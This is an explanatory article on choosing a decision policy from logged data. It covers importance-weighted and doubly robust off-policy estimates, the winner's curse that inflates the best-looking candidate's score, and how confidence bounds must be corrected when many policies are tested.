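# Winner's curse and multiple comparisons when choosing a policy from logged data

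## What does choosing a policy from logged data involve?

A policy is a rule that, in a given situation, picks an action or assigns a probability to each available action. A website follows a policy when it decides which advertisement to show a visitor, and doctors follow one, usually unwritten, when they decide how to treat a patient. An organisation that runs a policy builds up records of the situations it met, the actions it took and the outcomes. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how well a different policy would do, before anyone has tried it. An organisation with several candidate policies can score them all on the same records and deploy the one that looks best.

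It is hard to choose a policy from logged data because each record shows the outcome of only one action. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that a website records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient fared under one treatment but not how the same patient would have fared under the alternatives. The outcome is therefore missing whenever a candidate policy would have chosen a different action from the one recorded.

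People accept this handicap because trying a bad policy can do damage. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes experiments in the real setting as often "unsafe, illegal, or costly". *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) gives the example of a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already have a treatment, and an analysis of past cases might suggest a better one, but if the new treatment is actually worse, more patients could die while it is being tested. Even on a website, where the stakes are lower, testing every new idea on real users takes time and money.

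### Single decisions

In the simplest setting, called a contextual bandit, decisions don't affect one another. For each decision, the decision-maker sees a context x, such as what a website knows about a visitor, takes an action a, and receives a reward r. Here the reward is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The logged data are n records, each with a context, an action and a reward. The behaviour policy μ is the rule used to choose the logged actions, and μ(a|x) is the probability of choosing action a in context x under that rule.

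The value of a policy π is the average reward it would obtain if deployed:

V(π) = average over contexts x of Σₐ π(a|x) · r̄(x, a),

where r̄(x, a) is the mean reward of action a in context x. If π itself had collected the records, their average reward would estimate V(π) directly. Since μ collected them, they contain the actions in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting, also called inverse propensity weighting, corrects the proportions by giving each record the weight w = π(a|x)/μ(a|x). The estimate is the average weighted reward:

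V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ.

Suppose a log has two actions, A and B, and no context. The behaviour policy took A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The reward is 1 with probability 0.45 for A and 0.70 for B, and otherwise 0, so the behaviour policy has value 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.50. A candidate that takes A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time has value 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60. An analyst with only the log does not know this value, but can estimate it by weighting each A record by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each B record by 0.6/0.2 = 3. On average the weighted reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.70 = 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60, the candidate's true value.

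The same holds for any number of actions and contexts. In context x, the expected weighted reward is Σₐ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)] · r̄(x, a). The two μ terms cancel, leaving the expected reward under π. The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means that it can be too high or too low on any one dataset but is correct on average over many repetitions of the data collection.

The argument holds under three conditions. First, the behaviour policy must give some probability to every action that the candidate policy π might take. Otherwise the log may contain no records of that action to reweight, and Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, note that no estimator can in general escape the resulting bias. Second, the analyst needs the probabilities μ(a|x). A website can record them when it chooses each action, while a hospital usually has to estimate them from what its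 doctors did. Third, π must be fixed before anyone looks at these records, because an estimate selected for being the highest is too high on average.

### How far the estimate can be off

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one log. In the two-action log with n = 10,000, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is 0.005 for the behaviour policy, 0.010 for the candidate that takes B 60% of the time, and 0.017 for a candidate that always takes B. If the behaviour policy had taken B only 1% of the time, the standard error for always taking B would be 0.083. That estimate would depend on about 100 records, each with a weight of 100, so a few lucky rewards would change it a lot.

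Agarwal and Kakade give the general formula. For a policy fixed in advance, the variance of the importance-weighted estimate is

(1/n) · { E[w² σ²(x, a)] + Var[w · r̄(x, a)] },

where σ²(x, a) is the variance of the reward for a given context and action, and the averages run over the behaviour policy's records. The first term comes from noise in the rewards and the second from chance in which contexts and actions turned up. Both grow roughly with the square of the weights, so the estimate deteriorates quickly as the candidate moves away from the behaviour policy.

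The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of records that would give about the same accuracy if the candidate itself had collected them. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) describes it for a variant of the estimate that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the original two-action log of 10,000 records, the effective sample size is about 5,000 for the candidate that takes B 60% of the time. For the candidate that always takes B, it is about 2,000, which is the number of B records.

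### Sequences of decisions

Many decisions come in sequences, where one action changes the situation in which the next is chosen. For example, a doctor adjusts a dose every day, and today's dose affects tomorrow's symptoms. Each record is then a trajectory, the list of situations, actions and rewards from start to finish, and n is the number of trajectories. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards weighted less. The value of a policy is its expected return.

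Importance weighting carries over. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probabilities for the actions, and the environment's probabilities for the starting situation, the rewards and the moves from one situation to the next. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the analyst divides one probability by the other. The weight of a trajectory of H steps is therefore

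w = [π(a₁|x₁)/μ(a₁|x₁)] × … × [π(a_H|x_H)/μ(a_H|x_H)],

and the analyst can compute it without knowing how the environment works.

Products of many ratios tend to be either tiny or enormous. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a decision-maker walks around a ring of states, going left or right at each step. If the behaviour policy goes right 40% of the time and the candidate 60%, a fairly mild disagreement, their formula gives a variance for the weight of about 3.7 after 10 steps, 2,200 after 50 and 5 million after 100. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of horizon.

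Thomas tested importance weighting on a walk on a four-by-four grid that lasts at most 100 moves, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy moves at random, and the candidate policy has a true value of about 0.900. The estimate from 500,000 trajectories was also 0.900, as expected from the theory. But about 70% of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261, even though no real return can exceed 1. With only a handful of trajectories, the estimate would usually be far too low and occasionally far too high. Weighting each reward only by the action ratios up to that moment reduced the largest value on the same trajectories to 1.601, but this does not remove the exponential growth in general.

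### Model-based and doubly robust estimates

A model-based estimate, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, uses no weights. The analyst fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward from the context and the action, then averages its predictions for the actions the candidate would take. Because this method doesn't divide by small probabilities, its variance is usually much lower. The gain can be very large for sequences. Yin and colleagues report that, in problems with a small, finite set of situations, the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially. However, the estimate is biased when the model is wrong. If a model for the two-action log predicts 0.50 for action B when the true value is 0.70, the candidate's estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.48, which makes a better policy look worse than the current one.

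A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with importance-weighted prediction errors:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · [rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }.

With the faulty model above, the B records show rewards 0.20 higher than predicted. They make up 20% of the log and have a weight of 3, so the correction averages 0.2 × 3 × 0.20 = 0.12 and brings the estimate back to 0.60. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the reward model or the behaviour probabilities are accurate, provided that the analyst fits the model on other records. A good model also reduces the variance, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole rewards. With a perfect model, the standard error in the two-action example drops from 0.010 to 0.0065, and the remaining error comes from noise in the rewards that no model can predict. The weights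 remain a problem over long sequences, and Yin and colleagues list both the doubly robust estimate and plain importance weighting as exponential in the number of steps.

### A lower confidence bound for one policy

Before replacing a policy that works, a decision-maker wants to know how bad the new one might plausibly be. A lower confidence bound is a number, computed from the data, that lies below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a large log and δ = 0.05, the usual bound is

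L(π) = V̂(π) − 1.645 × SE,

where SE is the standard error, which the analyst estimates as the standard deviation of the n weighted rewards divided by √n. A normally distributed estimate exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, and those are the only occasions on which L(π) comes out above V(π). The bound is one-sided because the dangerous mistake is to think a policy better than it is. For δ = 0.01 the multiplier rises to 2.326.

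The 5% is the failure rate over repetitions of the whole data collection, for one policy fixed beforehand. It also relies on the estimate being close to normal, which is reasonable when n is large and the weights are moderate. Importance-weighted returns often have a long upper tail, in which case n may need to be very large. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tested a bound of this type in simulations with a skewed distribution and between 20 and 2,000 samples. They used the slightly larger multiplier that Student's t distribution gives for small samples. The bound failed less than the permitted 5% of the time with few samples, and its failure rate approached 5% as the number of samples grew. For other distributions, it can fail more than 5% of the time.

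Some bounds need no normal approximation, but they are wider. If no weight exceeds w_max, the analyst can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, and subtract a margin of w_max · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the candidate that takes B 60% of the time, this margin is 0.037, compared with 0.016 from the normal approximation.

### Where the candidates come from

In practice there is rarely just one candidate policy. Training a policy by machine learning requires choosing an algorithm and its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. The result also depends on the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. Each training run can produce several checkpoints, or saved versions of the policy, and any of them could be deployed. Training three algorithms with five learning rates and four seeds each,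 and saving five checkpoints per run, produces 300 candidates. Simpler policies can also have many versions, since "treat if the risk score is above t" is a different policy for each threshold t.

In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, researchers trained policies with different hyperparameters on one historical data set and ranked them by the return that each policy's own learned model predicted. The choice mattered because some settings produced policies that had learned nothing useful. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robotics work that varies the algorithm as well as the hyperparameters. The candidate policies can also be a short list drawn up in advance. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) used doubly robust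 estimates to rank such a list on the records of past randomised experiments, including an e-mail marketing trial with 64,000 observations.

### A running example

The following sections all use the same numbers. An organisation has n = 10,000 records, a current policy with a known value of 0.50, and K candidate policies. Taken alone, each candidate's estimate is normally distributed around that candidate's true value, with a standard error of 0.02. This standard error is realistic. In the two-action log, the estimate for a policy that always takes B would have about the same standard error if the behaviour policy had taken B 16% of the time.

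The organisation will replace its current policy only if the candidate's lower confidence bound at δ = 0.05 is above 0.50. The margin is 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.033, so a candidate needs an estimate above 0.533. For example, a candidate with an estimate of 0.54 has a bound of 0.507 and passes. A single candidate fixed in advance passes 5% of the time if its true value is exactly 0.50, as intended. It passes about 44% of the time if its true value is 0.53, and about 80% if it is 0.55. Even with 10,000 records and only one candidate, the organisation will therefore often turn down a modest improvement.

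## Why is the best-looking policy usually worse than its estimate?

Suppose the organisation in the running example has ten candidate policies, each with a true value of 0.50, the same as its current policy. Each estimate equals 0.50 plus an error, typically of about 0.02. The candidate with the highest estimate is the one with the luckiest error. Its estimate averages 0.531, but deploying it would yield 0.50.

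This upward bias is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions in which several companies bid for something of uncertain value, such as the right to drill for oil. The company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and often pays too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

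A single decision-maker comparing several options faces the same problem, even without rival bidders. In 1984 Harrison and March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a decision-maker expected and what happened. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. They called this effect the optimizer's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that report improvements from data-driven policies. All but two relied on model-based estimates, which the curse can inflate.

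### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose an analyst could collect the data twice. In the first log, candidate A scores 0.52 and candidate B scores 0.48. In the second, the scores are reversed. Each candidate averages 0.50 over the two logs, but the winning score is 0.52 both times.

Jensen's inequality makes this general. For any convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The maximum of a list of numbers is a convex function of the list, so

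E[max_k V̂(π_k)] ≥ max_k E[V̂(π_k)] = max_k V(π_k).

The equality on the right holds because each estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best candidate's true value. The chosen candidate can't be better than the best one, so on average its true value is no higher than its estimate.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that doesn't need convexity. The winner is the candidate with the highest estimate, so in every log its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate. The best candidate's estimate equals its true value on average. The winner's estimate therefore averages at least the best candidate's true value, and it averages more if another candidate sometimes gets a higher estimate than the best one.

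Importance weighting is still unbiased for any fixed candidate. If the analyst always looked at candidate 7, the estimate would be right on average. The bias appears because the analyst instead picks whichever candidate's estimate came out high in each log.

### How large the bias is

The size of the bias is easiest to calculate when all K candidates have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors. The bias is then the standard error multiplied by m_K, the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula, which for the maximum is

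m_K = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. In the running example, where the standard error is 0.02, the results are:

| Number of candidates K | m_K | Average of the highest estimate | Approximation √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.531 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.550 | 3.03 |
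| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.565 | 3.72 |

Much of the inflation in the highest estimate comes from the first ten candidates. Going from one candidate to ten adds 0.031, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.015. Even with 100 candidates, none better than the current policy, the highest estimate averages 0.550, the same as for a single candidate whose true value is 0.55. Someone who sees only the winning estimate can't tell these two cases apart.

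The approximation in the last column is too high for small K, but it shows how slowly the bias grows. It also comes from a short argument. Let Z be the largest of K standard normal errors. For any positive number t, Jensen's inequality gives exp(t · E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)]. The term exp(tZ) belongs to one of the K errors, so it is no larger than the sum of the corresponding terms for all of them, and that sum has expectation K · exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

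E[Z] ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K). This upper limit holds however the errors are related, because the argument doesn't require them to be independent. More data reduce the bias, which is proportional to the standard error. Four times as many records would halve every bias in the example.

Candidates scored on the same records rarely have independent errors. Two checkpoints from one training run, for example, may choose the same action in most situations and so receive the same weighted reward on most records. An example from Smith and Winkler's paper, which Ben-Haim reproduces, shows how this affects the bias. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high and the decision-maker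 chooses an overestimated option. If both errors always go in the same direction, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears.

Between these extremes, suppose that every pair of candidates has the same correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every estimate equally and averages zero, so only the separate parts create a bias, which becomes

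SE · √(1 − ρ) · m_K.

For 100 equally good candidates in the running example, the bias falls from 0.050 to 0.035 if the correlation is 0.5, and to 0.016 if it is 0.9.

Real differences between the candidates also shrink the bias, because a clearly better candidate usually wins on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. With a standard error of 0.02, their results imply a bias of 0.017 when all three true values are equal. If the true values are 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, the bias is 0.011 and the best option wins 73% of the time. If the spacing is 0.04, the bias is 0.004 and the best option wins 92% of the time. These figures come from their 2007 correction of an error in the original simulation, which had given less than half of the correct bias for the 0.02 spacing.

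### A biased estimate and a bad choice

An inflated estimate doesn't necessarily mean the organisation has chosen badly. If every candidate has a true value of 0.50, all are equally good choices, however misleading the winner's estimate is. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of randomised experiments, separates three quantities that are easy to confuse. Let π̂ be the candidate with the highest estimate and π* the one with the highest true value.

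- The selective winner's curse, V̂(π̂) − V(π̂), is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value. It tells the organisation how far results will fall short of the forecast.
- The global winner's curse, V̂(π̂) − V(π*), is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best candidate. It matters to someone who wants to know how good the best available policy is.
- Regret, V(π*) − V(π̂), is what the organisation loses by deploying the winner instead of the best candidate.

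When the global curse is subtracted from the selective curse, the winner's estimate cancels:

[V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)] − [V̂(π̂) − V(π*)] = V(π*) − V(π̂).

The selective curse therefore equals the global curse plus regret. Regret is never negative, and Jensen's inequality shows that the global curse is not negative on average. The shortfall after deployment can come from an inflated estimate of what the best policy can do, from a failure to pick that policy, or from both.

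With two candidates, all three can be calculated. Berman and colleagues give the expected regret as d · Φ(−d/s), where d is the gap between the true values and s is the standard error of the difference between the estimates. This is the cost of choosing the worse candidate multiplied by the probability of doing so. Two independent estimates with standard errors of 0.02 have s = 0.028, which gives these averages:

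| Gap in true value | Chance of choosing the worse candidate | Selective curse | Global curse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (equally good) | 0.0113 | 0.0113 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 24% | 0.0088 | 0.0040 | 0.0048 |
| 0.06 | 2% | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

The estimate is most inflated when the candidates are equally good, when the choice between them doesn't matter. Average regret is small when the gap between candidates is narrow, because a wrong choice loses little, and also when it is wide, because wrong choices are rare. A gap of 0.02 is close to the worst case in this example, and even there the organisation loses less than 0.005 on average. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, also distinguishes the over-optimistic forecast, which is the problem, from the decision, which may be sensible.

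Lowering the winner's estimate after the choice may improve the forecast, but regret stays the same because the organisation still deploys the same policy. Using only part of the data to choose makes a wrong choice more likely. This is why Berman and colleagues find that choosing the policy with the highest estimate from all the data does well on regret.

That reassuring result depends on the errors being similar across candidates. Let e(π) = V̂(π) − V(π) be the error in a candidate's estimate. Then

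V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [e(π̂) − e(π*)].

The first bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate, so regret is at most the difference between the two errors. An error that raises every estimate by 0.10 would make the forecast 0.10 too high without changing the choice, but an error that raises only some of the estimates can lead the organisation to choose a worse policy.

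### Candidates far from the behaviour policy

Estimates from logged data often have very unequal errors, because they are noisier for candidates further from the behaviour policy, as in the two-action log. In an ordinary randomised experiment, the analyst can assign equal numbers of people to each option, so the estimates tend to be about equally precise.

When there are many candidates, those with noisier estimates tend to fill the top ranks, although with just two equally good candidates and normal errors, the noisier one ranks first only half the time. Suppose that 50 candidates stay close to the behaviour policy and have a true value of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.01. Another 50 depart from it and have a true value of 0.47 and a standard error of 0.04. If all the errors are independent, the highest estimate averages about 0.522 in the first group and 0.560 in the second, and the organisation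 will choose one of the worse candidates about 99% of the time. If its current policy also has a value of 0.50, it will expect to gain about 0.06 but will lose 0.03.

Ranking the candidates by their lower confidence bounds instead would penalise the noisy ones. At δ = 0.05, the highest bound averages about 0.506 among the candidates close to the behaviour policy and 0.494 among the others, so the chosen policy would usually come from the better group.

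### When the worse policy wins most of the time

Even with only two candidates, importance weighting can favour the worse policy in most logs, although both estimates are unbiased. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) calls a selection method unfair if it is more likely to choose a worse policy than the best one.

Unfairness can arise without any reweighting. If one policy always earns 0.05 and another earns 1 with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing, the second is twice as good on average. But an analyst who tries each policy once will see the second do worse 90% of the time. Its estimate is unbiased only because rare, large overestimates offset the many underestimates.

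Importance weights make such lopsided distributions much more common. In an example by Doroudi and colleagues, a decision-maker moves along a chain of ten positions for 200 steps. Moving left earns 1 and leads back to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the last position, where every further move to the right earns 10. The behaviour policy chooses each direction half the time. One candidate policy goes left 99% of the time and has a true return of about 200, while the other goes right 99% of the time and returns about 1,700. With 1,000 logged trajectories, ordinary importance weighting gave the worse candidate the higher estimate about 60% of the time. The variant that divides by the sum of the weights did so about 95% of the time.

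This result comes from which trajectories the log contains, since the two candidates are equally far from the behaviour policy. A typical trajectory has around 100 moves in each direction, which gives it a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for either candidate. The few trajectories that most resemble a candidate therefore determine its estimate. Among 1,000 trajectories, the one with the most moves to the right has only about 120, and on average it collects the reward of 10 once or twice. The one with the most moves to the left collects a reward of 1 about 120 times, so it earns more. The log almost never shows what the better policy would achieve. An analyst could still identify that policy by fitting a model of the individual steps, since the log records where each move leads and what it earns.

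Doroudi and colleagues also show that importance weighting can favour policies that do well in short trajectories. In their second example, half the trajectories last two steps and half last 80. Candidate X nearly always takes the action that earns 1 per step in the short trajectories, and candidate Y nearly always takes the action that earns 1 per step in the long ones. The true return is about 1.4 for X and 39.6 for Y. Across 100 simulations, the median importance-weighted estimates were 0.98 for X and 0.010 for Y. The long trajectories almost always had negligible weights, so the estimates reflected only the short ones. This could matter for an educational game, where a bad policy may make students leave early.

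In a typical log of this kind, the winner's estimate is too low. X wins with an estimate of 0.98, below its true return. Jensen's inequality still holds because it concerns the average over all possible logs, and in a few of them a long trajectory with an enormous weight makes the estimate far too high. An organisation with only one log will probably never see such a case, and will choose the wrong policy.

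### Tuning hyperparameters on logged data

Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, tested the effects of searching automatically through many candidates. They simulated a contextual bandit with ten actions and rewards of 0 or 1, so they could calculate every policy's true value. Each experiment used 1,000 records to train policies and another 1,000 to score them by importance weighting. The search started from the behaviour policy and tried 1,000 combinations of hyperparameters, including the type of reward model and how strongly the policy favoured the actions with the highest predicted rewards. The search method, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, uses earlier scores to decide which settings to try next.

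The training and scoring records were separate, so the estimate for any setting fixed in advance was unbiased, but searching for the setting with the highest score still created a large bias. Saito and Nomura repeated the experiment 25 times for each of three behaviour policies, and the results depended on how good the behaviour policy was.

- When the behaviour policy chose actions at random, with a value of 0.501, the search found much better policies, although their scores overstated the improvement.
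- When the behaviour policy had a value of 0.580, the scores rose greatly during the search, but the true value of the selected policy hardly changed.
- When the behaviour policy had a value of 0.719, about 97% of the best achievable value, the search ended with a significantly worse policy. The scores showed a substantial improvement.

The last result is the most worrying because the behaviour policy was itself one of the options. The organisation would have done better to keep that policy, but could not have known this from the scores. Saito and Nomura found similar problems with doubly robust estimates.

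The same study also compared the adaptive search with one that picked settings at random. The random search was worse at finding high scores, but with the best behaviour policy it found policies with higher true values. The adaptive search had tried more settings whose values were greatly overestimated. A better optimiser can therefore lead to a worse policy, because it is also better at finding settings that score well only through estimation error.

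Saito and Nomura proposed ranking policies by a lower confidence bound and mixing each candidate with the behaviour policy, which gets more weight when the candidates tend to perform significantly worse. With the best behaviour policy, this prevented the large losses. Most of the benefit came from the mixing, which improved the final value by 23.6%, compared with 1.6% for the lower bound. However, the method searched more slowly when the behaviour policy was poor. On 100,000 real records from a fashion website, it raised the estimated click rate of the selected policy from 0.5199% to 0.5214%, averaged over five runs, but this difference is too small to show much.

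A later paper, *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025), describes another way tuning can go wrong, involving a hyperparameter that reduces variance but adds some bias. Analysts usually tune by training policies on part of the data and scoring them on the rest. Training on fewer records increases the variance but leaves the bias unchanged, so reducing variance appears more valuable than it would be with the full dataset, and the analyst may set the hyperparameter too high.

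Scoring policies on their own training data creates a different problem. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the true returns of successive policies during training with two estimates, one from the training episodes and one from separate validation episodes. The validation estimates stayed close to the true returns, including when performance fell. The training estimates were less reliable, probably because the same chance features of the data had shaped both the policies and their scores.

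## What happens to confidence bounds when many policies are tested?

An ordinary lower confidence bound at δ = 0.05 exceeds the policy's true value at most 5% of the time if the policy was fixed in advance. If an organisation computes this bound for every candidate and deploys any policy whose bound is above 0.50, each candidate adds another chance of error.

Suppose that K candidates in the running example all have a true value of exactly 0.50 and independent errors. Each one correctly fails the test with probability 0.95, so all of them fail with probability 0.95^K. The chance of at least one false approval is therefore

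1 − (1 − δ)^K.

If each policy's confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is about 10% for two candidates, 40% for 10 and 99.4% for 100. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two policies on the same data, each with error rate δ, can raise the overall error rate to as much as 2δ, and that a real search tests many more than two. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) calls picking a policy by its uncorrected bound "hypothesis fishing".

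With 100 such candidates, the highest estimate averages 0.550, so its ordinary lower bound averages 0.550 − 0.033 = 0.517. The organisation would conclude, with apparent 95% confidence, that the new policy is better by at least 0.017, when it is no better. Because the standard errors are equal, the candidate with the highest estimate also has the highest bound, so its bound is wrong whenever any of the 100 bounds is wrong, which is almost always.

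Correlation between the candidates reduces this problem. If every pair of the 100 candidates has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a false approval falls to about 56%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 19%, still nearly four times the permitted rate.

### The union bound and the Bonferroni correction

The simplest correction uses the union bound. Let A_k be the event that the bound for candidate k lies above that candidate's true value. Then

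P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_K) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_K).

If two bounds fail in the same log, the right-hand side counts that log twice and the left-hand side counts it once, so the sum can be too large but never too small. The argument doesn't require independent errors, which matters because all the candidates are evaluated on the same records.

The Bonferroni correction computes each bound with an error probability of δ/K instead of δ. The K error probabilities then add up to at most δ, so all K bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Such bounds are called simultaneous. The organisation can choose a candidate in any way it likes after seeing all the results, and the bound on its choice will still be valid because that bound is one of the K.

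For K = 100, each bound has an error probability of 0.0005, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 3.29 and the margin from 0.033 to 0.066. The winner's bound falls to 0.550 − 0.066 = 0.484 on average, and the false claim of an improvement disappears. The winner's estimate is still 0.550, which is too high as a forecast of the policy's performance.

| Number of candidates K | Multiplier | Margin | Average bound on the winner, if all are worth 0.50 | Chance that a candidate worth 0.55 passes |
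|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.033 | 0.467 | 80% |
| 10 | 2.58 | 0.052 | 0.479 | 47% |
| 100 | 3.29 | 0.066 | 0.484 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 0.078 | 0.487 | 8% |

As the last column shows, a policy that really is better by 0.05 usually passes when the organisation tests it alone, but usually fails when it is one of 100 candidates.

The margin itself grows slowly. The chance that a normally distributed estimate is more than t standard errors too high is at most exp(−t²/2). Setting this equal to δ/K and solving for t gives

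t = √(2 ln(K/δ)),

so the multiplier never needs to be larger than this. It grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of K. Going from 100 candidates to a million raises the multiplier only from 3.29 to 5.33.

The shares of δ don't have to be equal, as long as the organisation fixes them in advance and they add up to δ. Suppose it gives half of δ to one favourite and divides the rest equally among the other 99 candidates. If the favourite is worth 0.55, its chance of passing rises from 21% to 71%, while the chance for any other candidate worth 0.55 falls to 16%. An unequal split like this makes sense if the organisation has a real reason to prefer that candidate.

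### Bounds that don't assume normal errors

With K = 100, the normal approximation has to be accurate for errors that occur once in 2,000 logs, which is a lot to ask of importance-weighted data. The union bound also works with inequalities that hold for any sample size. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for each candidate becomes

w_max · √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)).

Here w_max is the largest possible weight. The only change from the bound for a single policy is that ln(K/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). If rewards ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the margin would be ten times as large. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the data, so the margin must be wide enough to hold even if every weighted reward is at one end of its range or the other. A single rare action can make w_max very large even if nearly all the weights are small.

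An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance that the analyst observes. Kuzborskij and colleagues state a version due to Maurer and Pontil. With a union bound over K candidates, its margin is

√(2s² · ln(2K/δ) / n) + 7 · w_max · ln(2K/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s² is the sample variance of the weighted rewards. The largest weight now appears only in the second term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n and so matters little in a large log. That term grows with ln K instead of its square root.

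Two candidates evaluated on the two-action log of 10,000 records illustrate the difference. One takes B 60% of the time when the behaviour policy took it 20%, so its largest weight is 3. The other always takes B when the behaviour policy took it 1% of the time, so its largest weight is 100.

| Type of bound | Largest weight 3: margin for K = 1 | Largest weight 3: margin for K = 100 | Largest weight 100: margin for K = 1 | Largest weight 100: margin for K = 100 |
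|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Hoeffding | 0.037 | 0.058 | 1.22 | 1.95 |

A margin above 1 is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a margin for the candidate with the large weights, even without a correction for multiple testing. The choice of inequality matters more here than the number of candidates.

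*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of this kind to compare policies with a baseline. It assumes that the behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least c, so no weight can exceed 1/c. It also checks each policy on several outcomes, such as customer retention and the cost of text messages, and each combination of policy and outcome is a separate test. In the case study, 2,949 policies and two outcomes make 5,898 tests.

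For long sequences of decisions, the largest possible weight may be extremely large. Thomas and colleagues therefore replace any weighted return above a cap c with c itself, so that c takes the place of w_max in the margin. Returns are never negative in their setting, so capping them can only lower the average, and a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. They use one-twentieth of the data to choose the cap and compute the bound on the rest. In simulations with a skewed distribution, this bound made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size, although the permitted rate was 5%, so its margin was much wider than necessary for that distribution.

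### Choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound

Simultaneous bounds also suggest a way to choose. The organisation can pick the policy with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate, a strategy that researchers call pessimism. Write L(π) = V̂(π) − m(π), where m(π) is the margin for policy π, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest L. If all the lower bounds hold, and the estimate for some other candidate π is not too low by more than its own margin, then

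V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) = V̂(π) − m(π) ≥ V(π) − 2m(π).

If the lower bound on π̂ is valid, the true value of π̂ is at least that bound. The bound is in turn at least V̂(π) − m(π), the lower bound on π, because π̂ has the highest lower bound. If V̂(π) is also at least V(π) − m(π), then π̂ is worse than π by at most 2m(π), twice the margin of π. When π is the best candidate and the errors are normal, both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ − δ/K, where the extra δ/K covers the chance that V̂(π) underestimates V(π) by more than m(π).

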